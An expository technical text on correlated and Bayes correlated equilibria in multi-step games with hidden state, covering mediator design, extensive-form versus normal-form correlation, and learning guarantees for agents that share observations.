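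Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, study this problem for games with a single step. The environment draws a state $s$ from a known distribution $\mu$, and each agent makes a private observation $o_i$, which economists call its type. The mediator commits in advance to a rule $\sigma(a \mid o, s)$ that draws a joint action from the state and everyone's observations, and privately tells each agent its own part. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, observation $o_i$, recommendation $a_i$ and alternative $b_i$,

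$$\sum_{s,\, o_{-i},\, a_{-i}} \mu(s)\, \mathbb{O}(o \mid s)\, \sigma(a \mid o, s) \big[ u_i(a, s) - u_i((b_i, a_{-i}), s) \big] \ge 0.$$

This is the obedience condition from the game without hidden state, averaged over what the agent does not know. It is still linear in $\sigma$, so a linear program can find the best rule for a small game. With only one possible state and no private observations, the condition reduces to the one for an ordinary correlated equilibrium.

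The mediator does not need to know the state, as long as its signal can depend on the state. Similarly, a doctor who orders a test does not know the diagnosis, but the choice of test determines how the result will depend on the diagnosis.

An example with a single agent shows how obedience limits the mediator. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2016), by Bergemann and Morris, a bank is solvent or insolvent with equal probability, and a depositor can stay or run. Running pays 0. Staying pays $y$ if the bank is solvent and −1 if it is not, with $y$ between 0 and 1. A regulator wants as few runs as possible. Let $\rho_G$ and $\rho_B$ be the probabilities that the regulator recommends running when the bank is solvent and insolvent. The depositor obeys a recommendation to stay if

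$$\tfrac12 (1-\rho_G)\, y - \tfrac12 (1-\rho_B) \ge 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \rho_B \ge 1 - y + y\rho_G.$$

The regulator's best choice is $\rho_G = 0$ and $\rho_B = 1 - y$. When $y = 0.9$, the average payoff from staying is −0.05, so the depositor always runs if the regulator reveals nothing. If the regulator reveals everything, the depositor runs half the time. Under the best choice, the regulator recommends running in a tenth of the insolvent cases and staying otherwise, and the depositor runs only 5 per cent of the time. The regulator could not always recommend staying, because the advice would then carry no information and the depositor would ignore it.

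The regulator's influence shrinks if the depositor has other sources. Suppose the depositor privately observes a signal that is correct with probability $q > 1/2$, and the regulator knows what it was. The condition becomes

$$\rho_B \ge \max\{q(1+y),\, 1\} - y + y\rho_G.$$

With $y = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, the depositor must run in at least 43 per cent of the insolvent cases, up from 10 per cent without the signal. At $q = 0.825$, the minimum is about 67 per cent. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) shows that, in general, more information shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria, under a suitable definition of "more information" for many players. Better observations never hurt a team that chooses its policy jointly, but they reduce what a mediator can persuade self-interested agents to do.

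When the agents' interests agree, the obedience requirement need not restrict the mediator. In the hidden-bit game, it can announce the bit, and both agents will name it. With several self-interested agents, the mediator also has to decide whether to send its signals publicly or privately. In the examples that Bergemann and Morris discuss, public signals suit games in which each agent wants to do what the others do, since agents are more willing to follow advice they know their partners have also heard, while private signals suit games in which each wants to do the opposite of what the others do.

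### A mediator who has to ask

A mediator may have no view of the state or of the agents' observations and have to rely on reports. In a communication equilibrium, each agent privately reports its observation, the mediator draws a joint action from $\sigma(a \mid o)$ using the reports, and each agent hears its own part. Forges (1986) developed the concept in *An approach to communication equilibria*, and the economist Gerardi also credits Myerson's work of 1982 for the theory behind it. Honest reporting followed by obedience must be at least as good for each agent as any lie combined with any response to the advice. For every agent $i$, true observation $o_i$, false report $o_i'$ and rule $\delta$ for replacing recommended actions, this requires

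$$\sum_{s,\, o_{-i},\, a} \mu(s)\, \mathbb{O}(o \mid s) \big[ \sigma(a \mid o)\, u_i(a, s) - \sigma(a \mid o_i', o_{-i})\, u_i((\delta(a_i), a_{-i}), s) \big] \ge 0.$$

An agent might lie to get advice that it then exploits by disobeying, so ruling out lying and disobedience separately is not enough. In the bank example, the regulator can bring about strictly fewer outcomes if it has to ask the depositor about the private signal than if it already knows the signal.

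A mediator who can neither observe nor ask may still recommend to each agent a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation. The result is the ordinary correlated equilibrium applied to whole policies. The three kinds of mediator correspond to different advice distributions:

| Mediator | Advice may depend on | Agents must be willing to |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whole policies (correlated equilibrium) | Nothing but chance, $q(x)$ | Obey |
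| Collects reports (communication equilibrium) | The reported histories, $q(x \mid \tau)$ | Report honestly and obey |
| Sees everything (Bayes correlated equilibrium) | Histories and state, $q(x \mid \tau, s)$ | Obey |

In CHSH, for example, a mediator who collects both agents' bits can recommend answers that win every time. The agents have no reason to lie, since they win or lose together. In the hidden-bit game the agents have nothing to report, so only a mediator who sees the state can help.

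These conditions do not guarantee that trained agents will follow the advice. Obedience makes following it one equilibrium of the game, but there may be others. Bergemann and Morris assume that the mediator can select the equilibrium that the agents play. They point out that if the worst equilibrium might occur instead, the mediator can no longer restrict itself to recommending actions. Agents that learn from reward may settle on ignoring the signal altogether.

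Their analysis also covers only a single step, whereas in a POSG the mediator would advise the agents repeatedly as the state changes. Makris and Renou (2021) extend Bayes correlated equilibrium to games with several stages. In their equilibrium, the players report truthfully and obey as long as they have done so before, and the mediator is omniscient as long as the reports have been true. Once a player has lied, the mediator may have wrong information about the game and has to base its later advice on it.

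## When recommendations are revealed, and which deviations they must withstand

In a game with several steps, a mediator can give each agent all its recommendations before the first move or reveal them one action at a time. The timing determines what an agent knows when it considers deviating, and therefore which joint policies are equilibria. Papers call several of the resulting conditions "correlated equilibrium", and some are much easier to satisfy than others.

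### Whole policies or one action at a time

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a complete policy for every agent before the game and privately shows each agent its own. This is the one-shot definition applied to a game whose actions are whole policies. Each agent sees the mediator's advice for every local history, including histories it will never reach, and can use all of it to plan a deviation. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides et al.) gives the example of a traffic coordinator who sends autonomous vehicles complete routing policies before departure. Each vehicle can inspect its policy, and the coordinator has nothing to do during the trip.

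Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, defined a version in which the mediator still draws complete policies in advance, but each agent learns a recommended action only when it reaches the corresponding decision. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) compares the recommendations to sealed envelopes, one for each information set. In this literature, an information set is what an agent knows at a decision, which in a POSG is the agent's local history. The mediator fills the envelopes without knowing anything about the state.

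An agent that disobeys receives no further recommendations, while the other agents continue to receive and follow theirs. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) explains that the mediator can draw policies that assign actions only to histories an obedient agent could reach. Such policies contain no recommendations for an agent that has deviated, so the mediator needs no separate rule to withhold them.

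Other versions change when an agent decides whether to follow a recommendation, or what it is told after deviating. In the extensive-form coarse version of *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019), an agent must decide whether to follow each recommendation before seeing it. In the agent-form version, an agent keeps receiving recommendations after it deviates, but *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria* (2022) notes that each agent may deviate only once.

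| Equilibrium | What the agent knows when it decides | What it hears after deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | Its whole recommended policy | Nothing new, since it has heard everything |
| Extensive-form | Its recommendations so far, including the current one | Nothing |
| Agent-form | The current recommendation | Further recommendations |
| Extensive-form coarse | Its earlier recommendations only | Nothing |
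| Normal-form coarse | No recommendations | Nothing |

Every normal-form correlated equilibrium is also an extensive-form one, because an agent that has read its whole recommended policy can carry out any deviation available to an agent that sees each recommendation only on reaching the relevant decision point. Even very small games can have extensive-form correlated equilibria that are not normal-form ones.

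### The stop-or-enter game

Anagnostides and colleagues give an example with two steps. Player 1 first chooses whether to stop, which pays it 5/4, or to enter a second stage. There the two players simultaneously choose B or S, with these payoffs:

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the mediator always recommends entering, then tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend B to both players or S to both. In the second stage, neither player gains by disobeying, since a mismatch gives a payoff of 0. Player 1 expects $(2+1)/2 = 3/2$ from entering, which is more than 5/4. If player 1 learns the result of the toss only after entering, it has no reason to deviate, and the scheme is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium.

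If Player 1 sees its whole policy in advance, it knows before entering whether it will get 2 or 1. It can then enter when the policy prescribes B and stop when it prescribes S, which raises its average payoff to $(2 + 5/4)/2 = 13/8$. The normal-form equilibrium gap is therefore 1/8, and the gain from stopping when the policy prescribes S is 1/4.

Early disclosure also limits how the players can share the rewards. If Player 1 knows it will play S, it can get at most 1 by entering, so in any normal-form equilibrium where Player 1 always enters, its recommended policy must always choose B. Player 2 then plays B too, and the payoffs are 2 for Player 1 and 1 for Player 2. With step-by-step advice, each player can get an expected payoff of 3/2.

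### The threat of losing advice

The loss of later recommendations can also deter an agent from deviating. Suppose that before a game of Chicken the row driver can secretly take 0.3 from the column driver. The mediator advises against this, then picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability, so a row driver who obeys throughout expects 5, as before.

A row driver who takes the money and still hears the advice for Chicken expects 5.3. Without the advice, it faces a column driver who swerves two times in three, and expects 14/3 from either swerving or daring. Adding the 0.3 it took gives about 4.97, slightly less than the 5 it expects if it leaves the money. The scheme is an extensive-form equilibrium because a driver who takes the money gains 0.3 but loses advice worth 1/3. It is not a normal-form equilibrium, because a driver who has read its whole policy already knows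 the advice and can take the money without losing it.

The threat works only if the agent cannot find out its later recommendations another way. This is hard to ensure if the agent holds a trained policy network and its part of a seed drawn once per episode, because it can run the network on imagined histories to compute its recommendation in any situation. Such an agent effectively knows its whole recommended policy, so the normal-form condition is the relevant one.

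### Checking an extensive-form equilibrium

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, define the extensive-form condition using trigger deviations. A trigger is a local history $\tau_i$ together with a recommendation $a_i$. The agent obeys until it reaches $\tau_i$ and hears $a_i$. It then stops listening and follows a continuation plan $\pi_i'$ of its own. Let $\mu$ be the mediator's distribution over joint policies, $R_i$ the agent's total reward, and $\mathbf{1}[\tau_i, a_i]$ a variable that equals 1 if the trigger occurs and 0 otherwise. The condition is

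$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R_i\, \mathbf{1}[\tau_i, a_i]\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\, \pi_i'}\big[R_i\, \mathbf{1}[\tau_i, a_i]\big]$$

for every agent, trigger and continuation plan. On the left the agent obeys throughout, and on the right it switches to $\pi_i'$ at the trigger. It is enough to check deterministic plans.

In the first section's example, each agent has 42 local histories with two possible recommendations at each, which gives 84 triggers per agent. Finding the best continuation after each trigger is a single-agent planning problem, because the other agents keep following their recommendations. The normal-form condition instead has to hold for each of the $2^{42}$ policies that the mediator might recommend.

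Yorulmaz and Başar measure the gap by the largest gain from any single trigger. An agent can combine several triggers and act on whichever comes up first, so its total gain could be up to 84 times as large in this example. The two measures agree when the gap is zero, but the difference matters when comparing approximate results.

Von Stengel and Forges found that a polynomial number of constraints describes the set of extensive-form correlated equilibria of a two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves. This result does not cover most POSGs, because chance determines their states and observations.

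### Computing a normal-form equilibrium when everyone sees the state

If all agents see the state, the usual way to solve a game with several steps is backward induction. It starts with the last step, computes each player's expected payoff there, and uses those values as payoffs for the step before. This goes wrong in the stop-or-enter game because backward induction replaces the second stage with its average value of 3/2, but a player who has read its policy knows whether the stage is worth 2 or 1.

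Anagnostides and colleagues avoid the problem by using a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium at every state, where each player's expected payoff from obeying is the same for every recommendation. Knowing the recommendation in advance then gives a player no reason to seek out or avoid the state.

Every Nash equilibrium has this property, because a player who randomises must expect the same payoff from every action it uses. Other equilibria can have it too. In the second stage above, suppose the mediator picks (B, B), (S, S) or (B, S), each with probability 1/3. Each player then expects exactly 1 after either recommendation and cannot gain by disobeying. This is more than the 2/3 each player gets in the randomised Nash equilibrium, but less than 5/4, so Player 1 would stop.

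To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm guesses the constant payoff $\ell_i$ of each player from a grid with spacing $\eta$. Let $p_i(a_i)$ be the total probability of recommending $a_i$ to player $i$. For each guess, the algorithm adds the constraints

$$\ell_i\, p_i(a_i) \le \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \le (\ell_i + \eta)\, p_i(a_i)$$

to the obedience inequalities. Since $\ell_i$ is now a known number, the result is a linear program. At least one guess must succeed because a Nash equilibrium exists, although the algorithm does not need to find it.

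The algorithm then works backwards through the game. At each state $s$ and step $t$, it solves a one-shot game with payoffs

$$g_i(a) = r_{i,t}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \mathbb{P}_t(s' \mid s,a)\, \ell_{i,t+1}(s'),$$

where $\ell_{i,t+1}(s')$ is the constant payoff found for the next state. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently. A player's recommendation at one state therefore tells it nothing about what the others will do elsewhere, and from its point of view they are part of an ordinary single-agent environment. The errors add up over the steps, so the algorithm sets $\eta = \epsilon/H$ to keep the total below $\epsilon$.

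With $S$ states counted across all steps and at most $A$ actions per player, the running time is

$$S\,(AH/\epsilon)^{O(n)},$$

times a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the game. For a fixed number of players $n$, this is polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\epsilon$. No player can gain more than $\epsilon$ after any recommendation, even with a deviation that depends on the whole history.

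The guarantee does not cover how good the equilibrium is for the players, and in Chicken the constant-expectation requirement rules out every scheme that improves on Nash. A driver told to dare obeys only if the expected payoff from daring is at least 14/3, and a driver told to swerve obeys only if the expected payoff from swerving is at most 14/3. A driver who may hear either recommendation must expect the same payoff from both, so that payoff must be exactly 14/3. The other driver then swerves with probability 2/3 whichever recommendation the first driver hears, which gives the randomised Nash equilibrium. If one driver always hears the same recommendation, only the two equilibria without randomness remain. Applied to a single round of Chicken, the algorithm would therefore return an approximate Nash equilibrium, although a scheme that gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25 also satisfies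 the normal-form condition.

### Hardness with many players

The running time grows exponentially with the number of players. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid if the mediator draws its recommendations independently for each state, because computing an approximate normal-form equilibrium is then PPAD-hard even with only two steps. The result holds for games with $n+1$ players and two actions each at an accuracy of order $1/n$, and for three-player games with a constant number of states at exponentially fine accuracy.

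The proof places a guessing game before an arbitrary one-shot game. Chance selects one player, who shows heads or tails while an extra player, the tester, tries to show the opposite side. The one-shot game follows only if the selected player shows heads. In equilibrium the selected player must randomise, so on average it is indifferent between heads and tails. If its recommendation for the one-shot game implied an unusually high payoff, it would always show heads. The recommendations in the one-shot game must therefore form an approximate constant-expectation equilibrium, and finding one is PPAD-hard.

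A mediator could try to get around this by correlating its advice across states. In the stop-or-enter game, it can toss a coin to choose between "enter and play B" and "stop, but play S if you enter anyway", with matching advice for Player 2. Player 1 gets 2 in the first case and 5/4 in the second, and gains nothing by disobeying either recommendation. Whether such correlation allows efficient algorithms for many players is an open question.

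### Why hidden states cause difficulty

Backward induction requires solving the rest of the game from each state without knowing how the players got there. This is possible when the state is visible, because the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A local history is not enough, because what it implies about the hidden state and the other agents' observations can depend on the policies the agents followed earlier. In poker, a large bet is much stronger evidence of a good hand if the opponent rarely bluffs than if the opponent often does.

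Liu and Zhang identify this dependence as the essential obstacle to backward induction in games with hidden information. To solve the last step, the algorithm needs the earlier policies, but it has to compute those policies from the last step's values. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore state that their method does not directly extend to games with imperfect information.

No one yet knows whether an algorithm can find an approximate normal-form equilibrium of such a game in time polynomial in the size of its tree and $1/\epsilon$, even for two players. Such an algorithm could still be too slow for POSGs, because the tree lists every history separately and can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The algorithm for visible states also requires a full model of the game and a central computer, so agents that learn from experience cannot yet use it.

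### Three definitions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

The papers on learning with hidden states allow different strategy modifications, so they differ in what a policy must withstand to count as a correlated equilibrium. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a neural training method for teams and uses the most restrictive set of modifications.

| Paper | What a modification may depend on | Strength of the condition |
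|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The whole recommended policy | Normal-form correlated equilibrium, the strongest of the three |
| Liu and Zhang | The step, the agent's common and private information, and the action recommended now | Weaker than normal-form, but still implies a CCE |
| Li and colleagues | The recommended action only | Weakest, and does not imply a CCE |

Liu and colleagues define a modification as the replacement of one deterministic policy with another. Their algorithm treats the POSG as a one-shot game over whole policies, so it directly targets the normal-form condition.

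Liu and Zhang let an agent replace its recommended action at every step, using all the information it has at that point. After a deviation, the agent still receives the joint policy's recommendation for its new history. In the theft example, the row driver would therefore gain 0.3 unless the policy gives a thief uninformative advice. This can make their condition harder to satisfy than the extensive-form one.

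In another respect, Liu and Zhang's condition can be easier to satisfy than the extensive-form one, because the modification cannot depend on earlier recommendations that the agent did not follow. Suppose a second agent secretly presses X or Y with equal probability, and the mediator tells the first agent to choose A with X and B with Y. Choosing B gives the first agent 0.3 more reward than choosing A. It then receives a further reward of 1 if it correctly guesses which button the other agent pressed. An agent that always chooses B but remembers the recommendation guesses correctly every time and increases its average reward by 0.15. Liu and Zhang's definition rules out this deviation because the agent's own history shows B in both cases, and no permitted modification increases its expected reward. Their condition is therefore neither stronger nor weaker than the extensive-form one in general.

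Li and colleagues define a modification as a map from the agent's action set to itself that ignores the agent's history. An agent may play B whenever the policy recommends A, but it has to do so throughout the game. This leaves out many ordinary improvements. Suppose every episode starts from the same state, and an agent then sees a random bit and earns 1 for naming it. A policy that always names 0 is right half the time. Any modification that changes its behaviour makes it always name 1, which is also right half the time, so the equilibrium gap from that starting state is zero under this definition. Yet the agent could earn 1 by naming the bit it sees, so the CCE gap is 1/2.

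The same example shows that a product policy can satisfy this definition without being a Nash equilibrium. The earlier argument that the two coincide for product policies works only if modifications can depend on the local history. Li and colleagues' convergence proof uses another set of modifications, in which a network that takes the full state as input can change all the agents' policies together.

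## Learning guarantees for agents that share part of their history

Cars from the same fleet often share their observations, sometimes with a delay. Such sharing can remove the obstacle to backward induction, which is that the meaning of a local history depends on the policies that led to it. Liu and Zhang used sharing to design an algorithm that learns approximate equilibria of some POSGs with resources that grow more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. They also proved that sharing alone is not enough.

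### Two conditions, and why neither is enough alone

When the state is hidden, finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even for a single agent. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Those problems include all of PPAD, so PSPACE-hardness is a stronger sign of difficulty than PPAD-hardness.

Liu and Zhang extend this hardness result to games by adding a dummy agent that has only one action and always makes the same observation. Even if the two agents share everything they see, the real agent learns nothing from the dummy and still has to solve its original problem. Only the real agent can deviate, so the equilibrium gap is how far its policy falls short of the best one. An algorithm for approximate Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibria would therefore solve the single-agent problem. This works for cooperative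 games, where the dummy receives the same reward, and for zero-sum games, where it receives the opposite.

Informative observations do not help either if the agents cannot share them. Suppose the dummy now sees the full state but still has only one action, so it cannot pass on what it sees. The agents' combined observations identify the state perfectly, but the real agent has no more information than before, so computing any of the three equilibria is still PSPACE-hard.

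Moving from Nash to correlated equilibrium makes no difference in either construction, because each has only one decision-maker. These are worst-case results, so particular games may still be easy without one of the two conditions.

### Informative observations

Liu and Zhang measure how informative the observations are by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Let $b$ and $b'$ be two beliefs, that is, probability distributions over the states, and let $\mathbb{O}_h^{\top} b$ be the distribution of the joint observation that belief $b$ predicts. A POSG is $\gamma$-observable if, at every step and for all pairs of beliefs,

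$$\big\| \mathbb{O}_h^{\top} b - \mathbb{O}_h^{\top} b' \big\|_1 \ge \gamma\, \| b - b' \|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ must predict observations that differ, by at least a fraction $\gamma$ as much.

For example, a noisy sensor might show the true state with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise show one of the $S$ states uniformly at random. Under belief $b$, it shows state $s$ with probability $\gamma\, b(s) + (1-\gamma)/S$. The second term doesn't depend on the belief, so the predictions under $b$ and $b'$ differ by exactly $\gamma \|b - b'\|_1$. With two states and $\gamma = 0.5$, the sensor is right three times out of four. In the hidden-bit game, the agents observe nothing, so the prediction is the same under every belief and the condition fails for every positive $\gamma$.

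The condition applies to all the agents' observations taken together. If one robot sees only how far east a target is and another sees only how far north, their joint observation reveals its position and $\gamma = 1$, although neither robot could find the target alone.

### Planning with common information

Nayyar and colleagues developed the method in decentralised control. It divides what the agents know at step $h$ into the common information $c_h$, which all of them have, and the private information $p_{i,h}$, which only agent $i$ has. An imagined coordinator sees only the common information. It gives each agent a prescription rather than an action, since the right action may depend on what the agent sees privately. The prescription is a map $\lambda_{i,h}$ from the agent's private information to a distribution over its actions, and the agent applies it to its own private information.

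The coordinator's problem is a game with no hidden state. Its state is $c_h$, and its actions are the prescriptions. If the agents use the prescriptions $\lambda_h = (\lambda_{1,h}, \dots, \lambda_{n,h})$ now and play the equilibrium already found for later steps, agent $i$ expects

$$Q_{i,h}(c_h, \lambda_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[ r_{i,h}(s_h, a_h) + V_{i,h+1}(c_{h+1}) \,\big|\, c_h, \lambda_h \big].$$

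The algorithm starts at the last step, where $V_{i,H+1} = 0$. For each possible $c_h$, it finds an equilibrium of the one-shot game with payoffs $Q_{i,h}$, records each agent's expected payoff as $V_{i,h}(c_h)$, and moves one step back. Play requires no actual coordinator, because every agent knows $c_h$ and can look up its own prescription.

Suppose agents share all observations and actions with a delay of one step. The common information is then everything up to the previous step, and each agent's private information is its current observation. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent has four deterministic prescriptions. In the last step of such a game, two robots each choose left or right. Both earn 1 if they both go to the side where a parcel lies, and 0 otherwise. Given the common information, the parcel is equally likely to be on either side. Each robot's camera independently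 shows the correct side with probability 0.8. The robots' expected reward is as follows.

| | Always left | Always right | Follow camera | Reverse camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always left** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Always right** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Follow camera** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| **Reverse camera** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Both robots following their cameras is an equilibrium, and so is both always going left. If earlier observations had raised the probability of left to 0.9, the robots would still earn 0.64 by following their cameras, but either one could raise this to 0.72 by always going left. The action a robot should take after seeing a given camera image can therefore depend on the common information.

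Listing the deterministic prescriptions quickly becomes impractical, since ten private observations and two actions already give each agent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them. Liu and Zhang avoid the list by using the fact that $Q_{i,h}$ is linear in each agent's prescription when the others' prescriptions are fixed. In this example, a prescription then consists of 20 probabilities, two for each observation. To find a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, the algorithm uses Blum and Mansour's method to run a separate swap-regret learner for each agent and each private observation.

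### When past policies stop mattering

To compute $Q_{i,h}$, the algorithm needs the probability of each state and each combination of private information, given $c_h$. Backward induction works only if this probability doesn't depend on the agents' earlier policies. Liu and Zhang call this condition strategy independence of beliefs.

In poker, beliefs about the hidden cards depend on the players' strategies, because the cards stay private while the bets are public. If players had to show each card one step after acting on it, a past bet would reveal nothing more, because everyone could already see the card. Sharing with a one-step delay therefore makes beliefs independent of strategy. The agents know all earlier observations and actions, so they can work out the probability of each state from the rules of the environment alone.

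Four other patterns of sharing have the same property. Where the last three refer to specific agents, they are stated for two, but they can be extended to more.

| Pattern | What everyone knows | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | All observations and past actions | Nothing |
| One-step delay | All earlier observations and actions | Each agent's current observation |
| One-way delay | Agent 1's observations at once, agent 2's one step later, and all past actions | Agent 2's current observation |
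| One agent controls the state | Agent 1's observations and past actions, and agent 2's observations after $d$ steps | Agent 2's last $d$ observations |
| Nobody controls the state | All observations after $d$ steps | Each agent's last $d$ observations |

The last two patterns allow longer delays because no agent can reveal its private information through the state. When agent 1 controls the state, agent 2's actions do not affect it, and agent 1 has no private information to reveal.

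All five patterns require agents to keep sharing information while they act, because their policies take the common information as an input. A correlated equilibrium also requires a shared random seed. If agents exchange observations in the simulator but lose the connection afterwards, they cannot carry out the policies they learned, and the guarantee does not apply.

### Truncating the common information

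Sharing by itself does not make planning fast. The running time grows in proportion to the number $C_h$ of possible values of the common information, and also depends on the number $P_h$ of combinations of private information. If the agents forget nothing, then however they share,

$$C_h P_h \ge (OA)^{h-1},$$

where $O$ and $A$ are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. Sharing moves information from the private part to the common part without reducing the total. Two agents with two observations and two actions each have $O = A = 4$, so by step 10 the product is at least $16^9$, or about 69 billion.

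Liu and Zhang therefore keep only the last $L$ steps of the common information. To estimate the state, the algorithm assumes that all states were equally likely $L$ steps ago and updates this belief with the observations since then. The starting belief is usually wrong, but informative observations gradually correct it. For example, two observers use the sensor that is right three times out of four to estimate a fixed hidden bit. One starts with a probability of 0.5 that the bit is 1, and the other starts with 0.9. Each reading of 1 triples the odds that the bit is 1. After four such readings, the observers' probabilities are about 0.988 and 0.999, so the difference has shrunk from 0.4 to about 0.01.

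Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved a general version of this for single agents. In a $\gamma$-observable problem, the average error from the wrong starting belief falls exponentially with $L$, and a window of

$$L \ge C\gamma^{-4} \log(S/\epsilon)$$

steps brings it down to $\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. The error need only be small on average over histories. This matters because some rare histories leave the state very uncertain, and a method that had to handle all of them accurately could again need an exponentially large memory.

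The truncated game is only an approximation, and an equilibrium of it may leave agents with something to gain in the real game. Liu and Zhang bound the real equilibrium gap by

$$2H\epsilon_r + H^2\epsilon_z + H\epsilon_e.$$

Here $\epsilon_r$ is the average error in predicting an agent's reward at one step, $\epsilon_z$ is the error in predicting what becomes common information next, and $\epsilon_e$ is the gap the solver leaves in each one-shot game. The prediction errors count twice because the approximate game can overstate the value of obeying and understate the value of deviating. The $\epsilon_z$ term grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong prediction at one step affects the expected reward at all later steps.

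If all three errors are 0.001 and the game lasts 10 steps, the bound is $0.02 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.13$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so this is 1.3 per cent of the most an agent could earn. Over 100 steps, the same errors give $0.2 + 10 + 0.1 = 10.3$, or about 10 per cent. A longer game therefore needs more accurate predictions, and so a longer window, to keep the gap at a fixed fraction of the total reward.

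With truncation, the planning time for one-step delayed sharing is about $(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log(SH/\epsilon)}$. This growth is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent increases with the logarithm of the game's size. Planning time therefore grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) report in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* that Golowich and colleagues also showed that, under standard complexity assumptions, $\gamma$-observability alone does not allow a polynomial-time algorithm, even for a single agent.

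### Learning the game from experience

The algorithm so far has been given a complete description of the game. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate that description, and it can gather data only from the real game, not from the truncated approximation. Liu and Zhang solve this problem by using the policies that collect the data to define the approximate game.

The data-collecting policies first try to reach all hidden states that some policy can reach reasonably often. They then choose actions uniformly at random for the last few steps, so every short sequence of actions gets tried. The algorithm counts how often each combination of private information occurs with each truncated piece of common information, and how often each observation follows each joint action. From these counts it can predict the effect of any prescription, including ones no agent has used. Testing every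 deterministic prescription separately would require a number of episodes exponential in $P_h$.

The algorithm cannot identify which data-collecting policies explored well enough, so it produces several approximate games and finds a candidate equilibrium in each. It then computes each agent's best deviation from each candidate in every approximate game. Finally, it plays the candidates and the deviations in the real game and keeps the candidate from which agents gained least by deviating. Reward alone is not enough to choose a candidate, since in Chicken the outcome with the highest total payoff is not an equilibrium.

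During training, the learner uses all agents' observations and actions, including those that stay private during play, so it relies on a form of privileged information. It never has access to the full state, whereas other methods train with the state visible.

For a $\gamma$-observable game with one-step delayed sharing, Liu and Zhang prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the algorithm finds an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, and that both its running time and the amount of data it needs are at most

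$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4} \log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\epsilon}} \log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The same bound holds for full sharing and the one-way delay. Delays of $d$ steps add $d$ to the logarithmic term in the exponent.

### What the bound means in numbers

For a game with four joint observations, four joint actions, ten states and ten steps, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, setting $C = 1$ and using natural logarithms gives an exponent of $16 \times \ln 8000$, or about 144, and $16^{144}$ is roughly $10^{173}$. The bound is therefore far larger than the number of complete joint histories in the game, which is only $16^{10}$, or about $10^{12}$.

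| Observability | Steps | Bound with $C = 1$, without the factor for $\delta$ | Complete joint histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 10 | $10^{173}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 10 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1,000 | $10^{262}$ | $10^{1204}$ |

The theorem therefore describes how the bound grows and does not provide a practical training budget. Making the game a hundred times longer adds about 1,192 digits to the number of histories but only 89 to the bound. Observation quality affects the bound far more than game length does, because $\gamma$ appears in the exponent raised to the fourth power.

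The true constant is also much larger than 1. The result that Liu and Zhang take from Golowich and colleagues guarantees only that each observation multiplies the error in the belief by at most $1 - \gamma^4/2^{40}$. This implies a $C$ of about a trillion and a window longer than any game anyone would train on. Beliefs can converge much faster, as in the sensor example, so short windows may work well in practice, but the proof does not show this.

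Adding agents is also a problem because $A$ and $O$ count joint actions and joint observations, so both grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has two actions and two observations, $AO$ is 16 for two agents and about a million for ten, and the bound raises this number to the same large power.

Liu and Zhang tested the algorithm on two small benchmarks, one in which two agents push boxes and one in which they must avoid the door that hides a tiger. At horizons of three to seven steps, it earned more than two earlier methods based on common information in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tiger task with seven steps, it earned 37.7, while the better of the other methods lost 8.0. Liu and Zhang also trained two standard neural methods, MAPPO and IPPO, with various delays in three cooperative tasks. Shorter delays led to faster learning and higher final reward, except for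 MAPPO in one task. Agents share the same reward in all of these tasks, and Liu and Zhang report reward rather than equilibrium gaps. The results support the claim that sharing helps teams, but do not show whether self-interested agents would follow the learned policies.

### What correlated equilibrium makes possible

The guarantee covers correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in games with any mixture of shared and conflicting interests. It covers Nash equilibria only in cooperative games and two-player zero-sum games. This difference arises because the algorithm solves one-shot games at each step. Regret learning finds approximate correlated equilibria of these games in polynomial time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. Sharing and observability address a separate difficulty, the hidden state.

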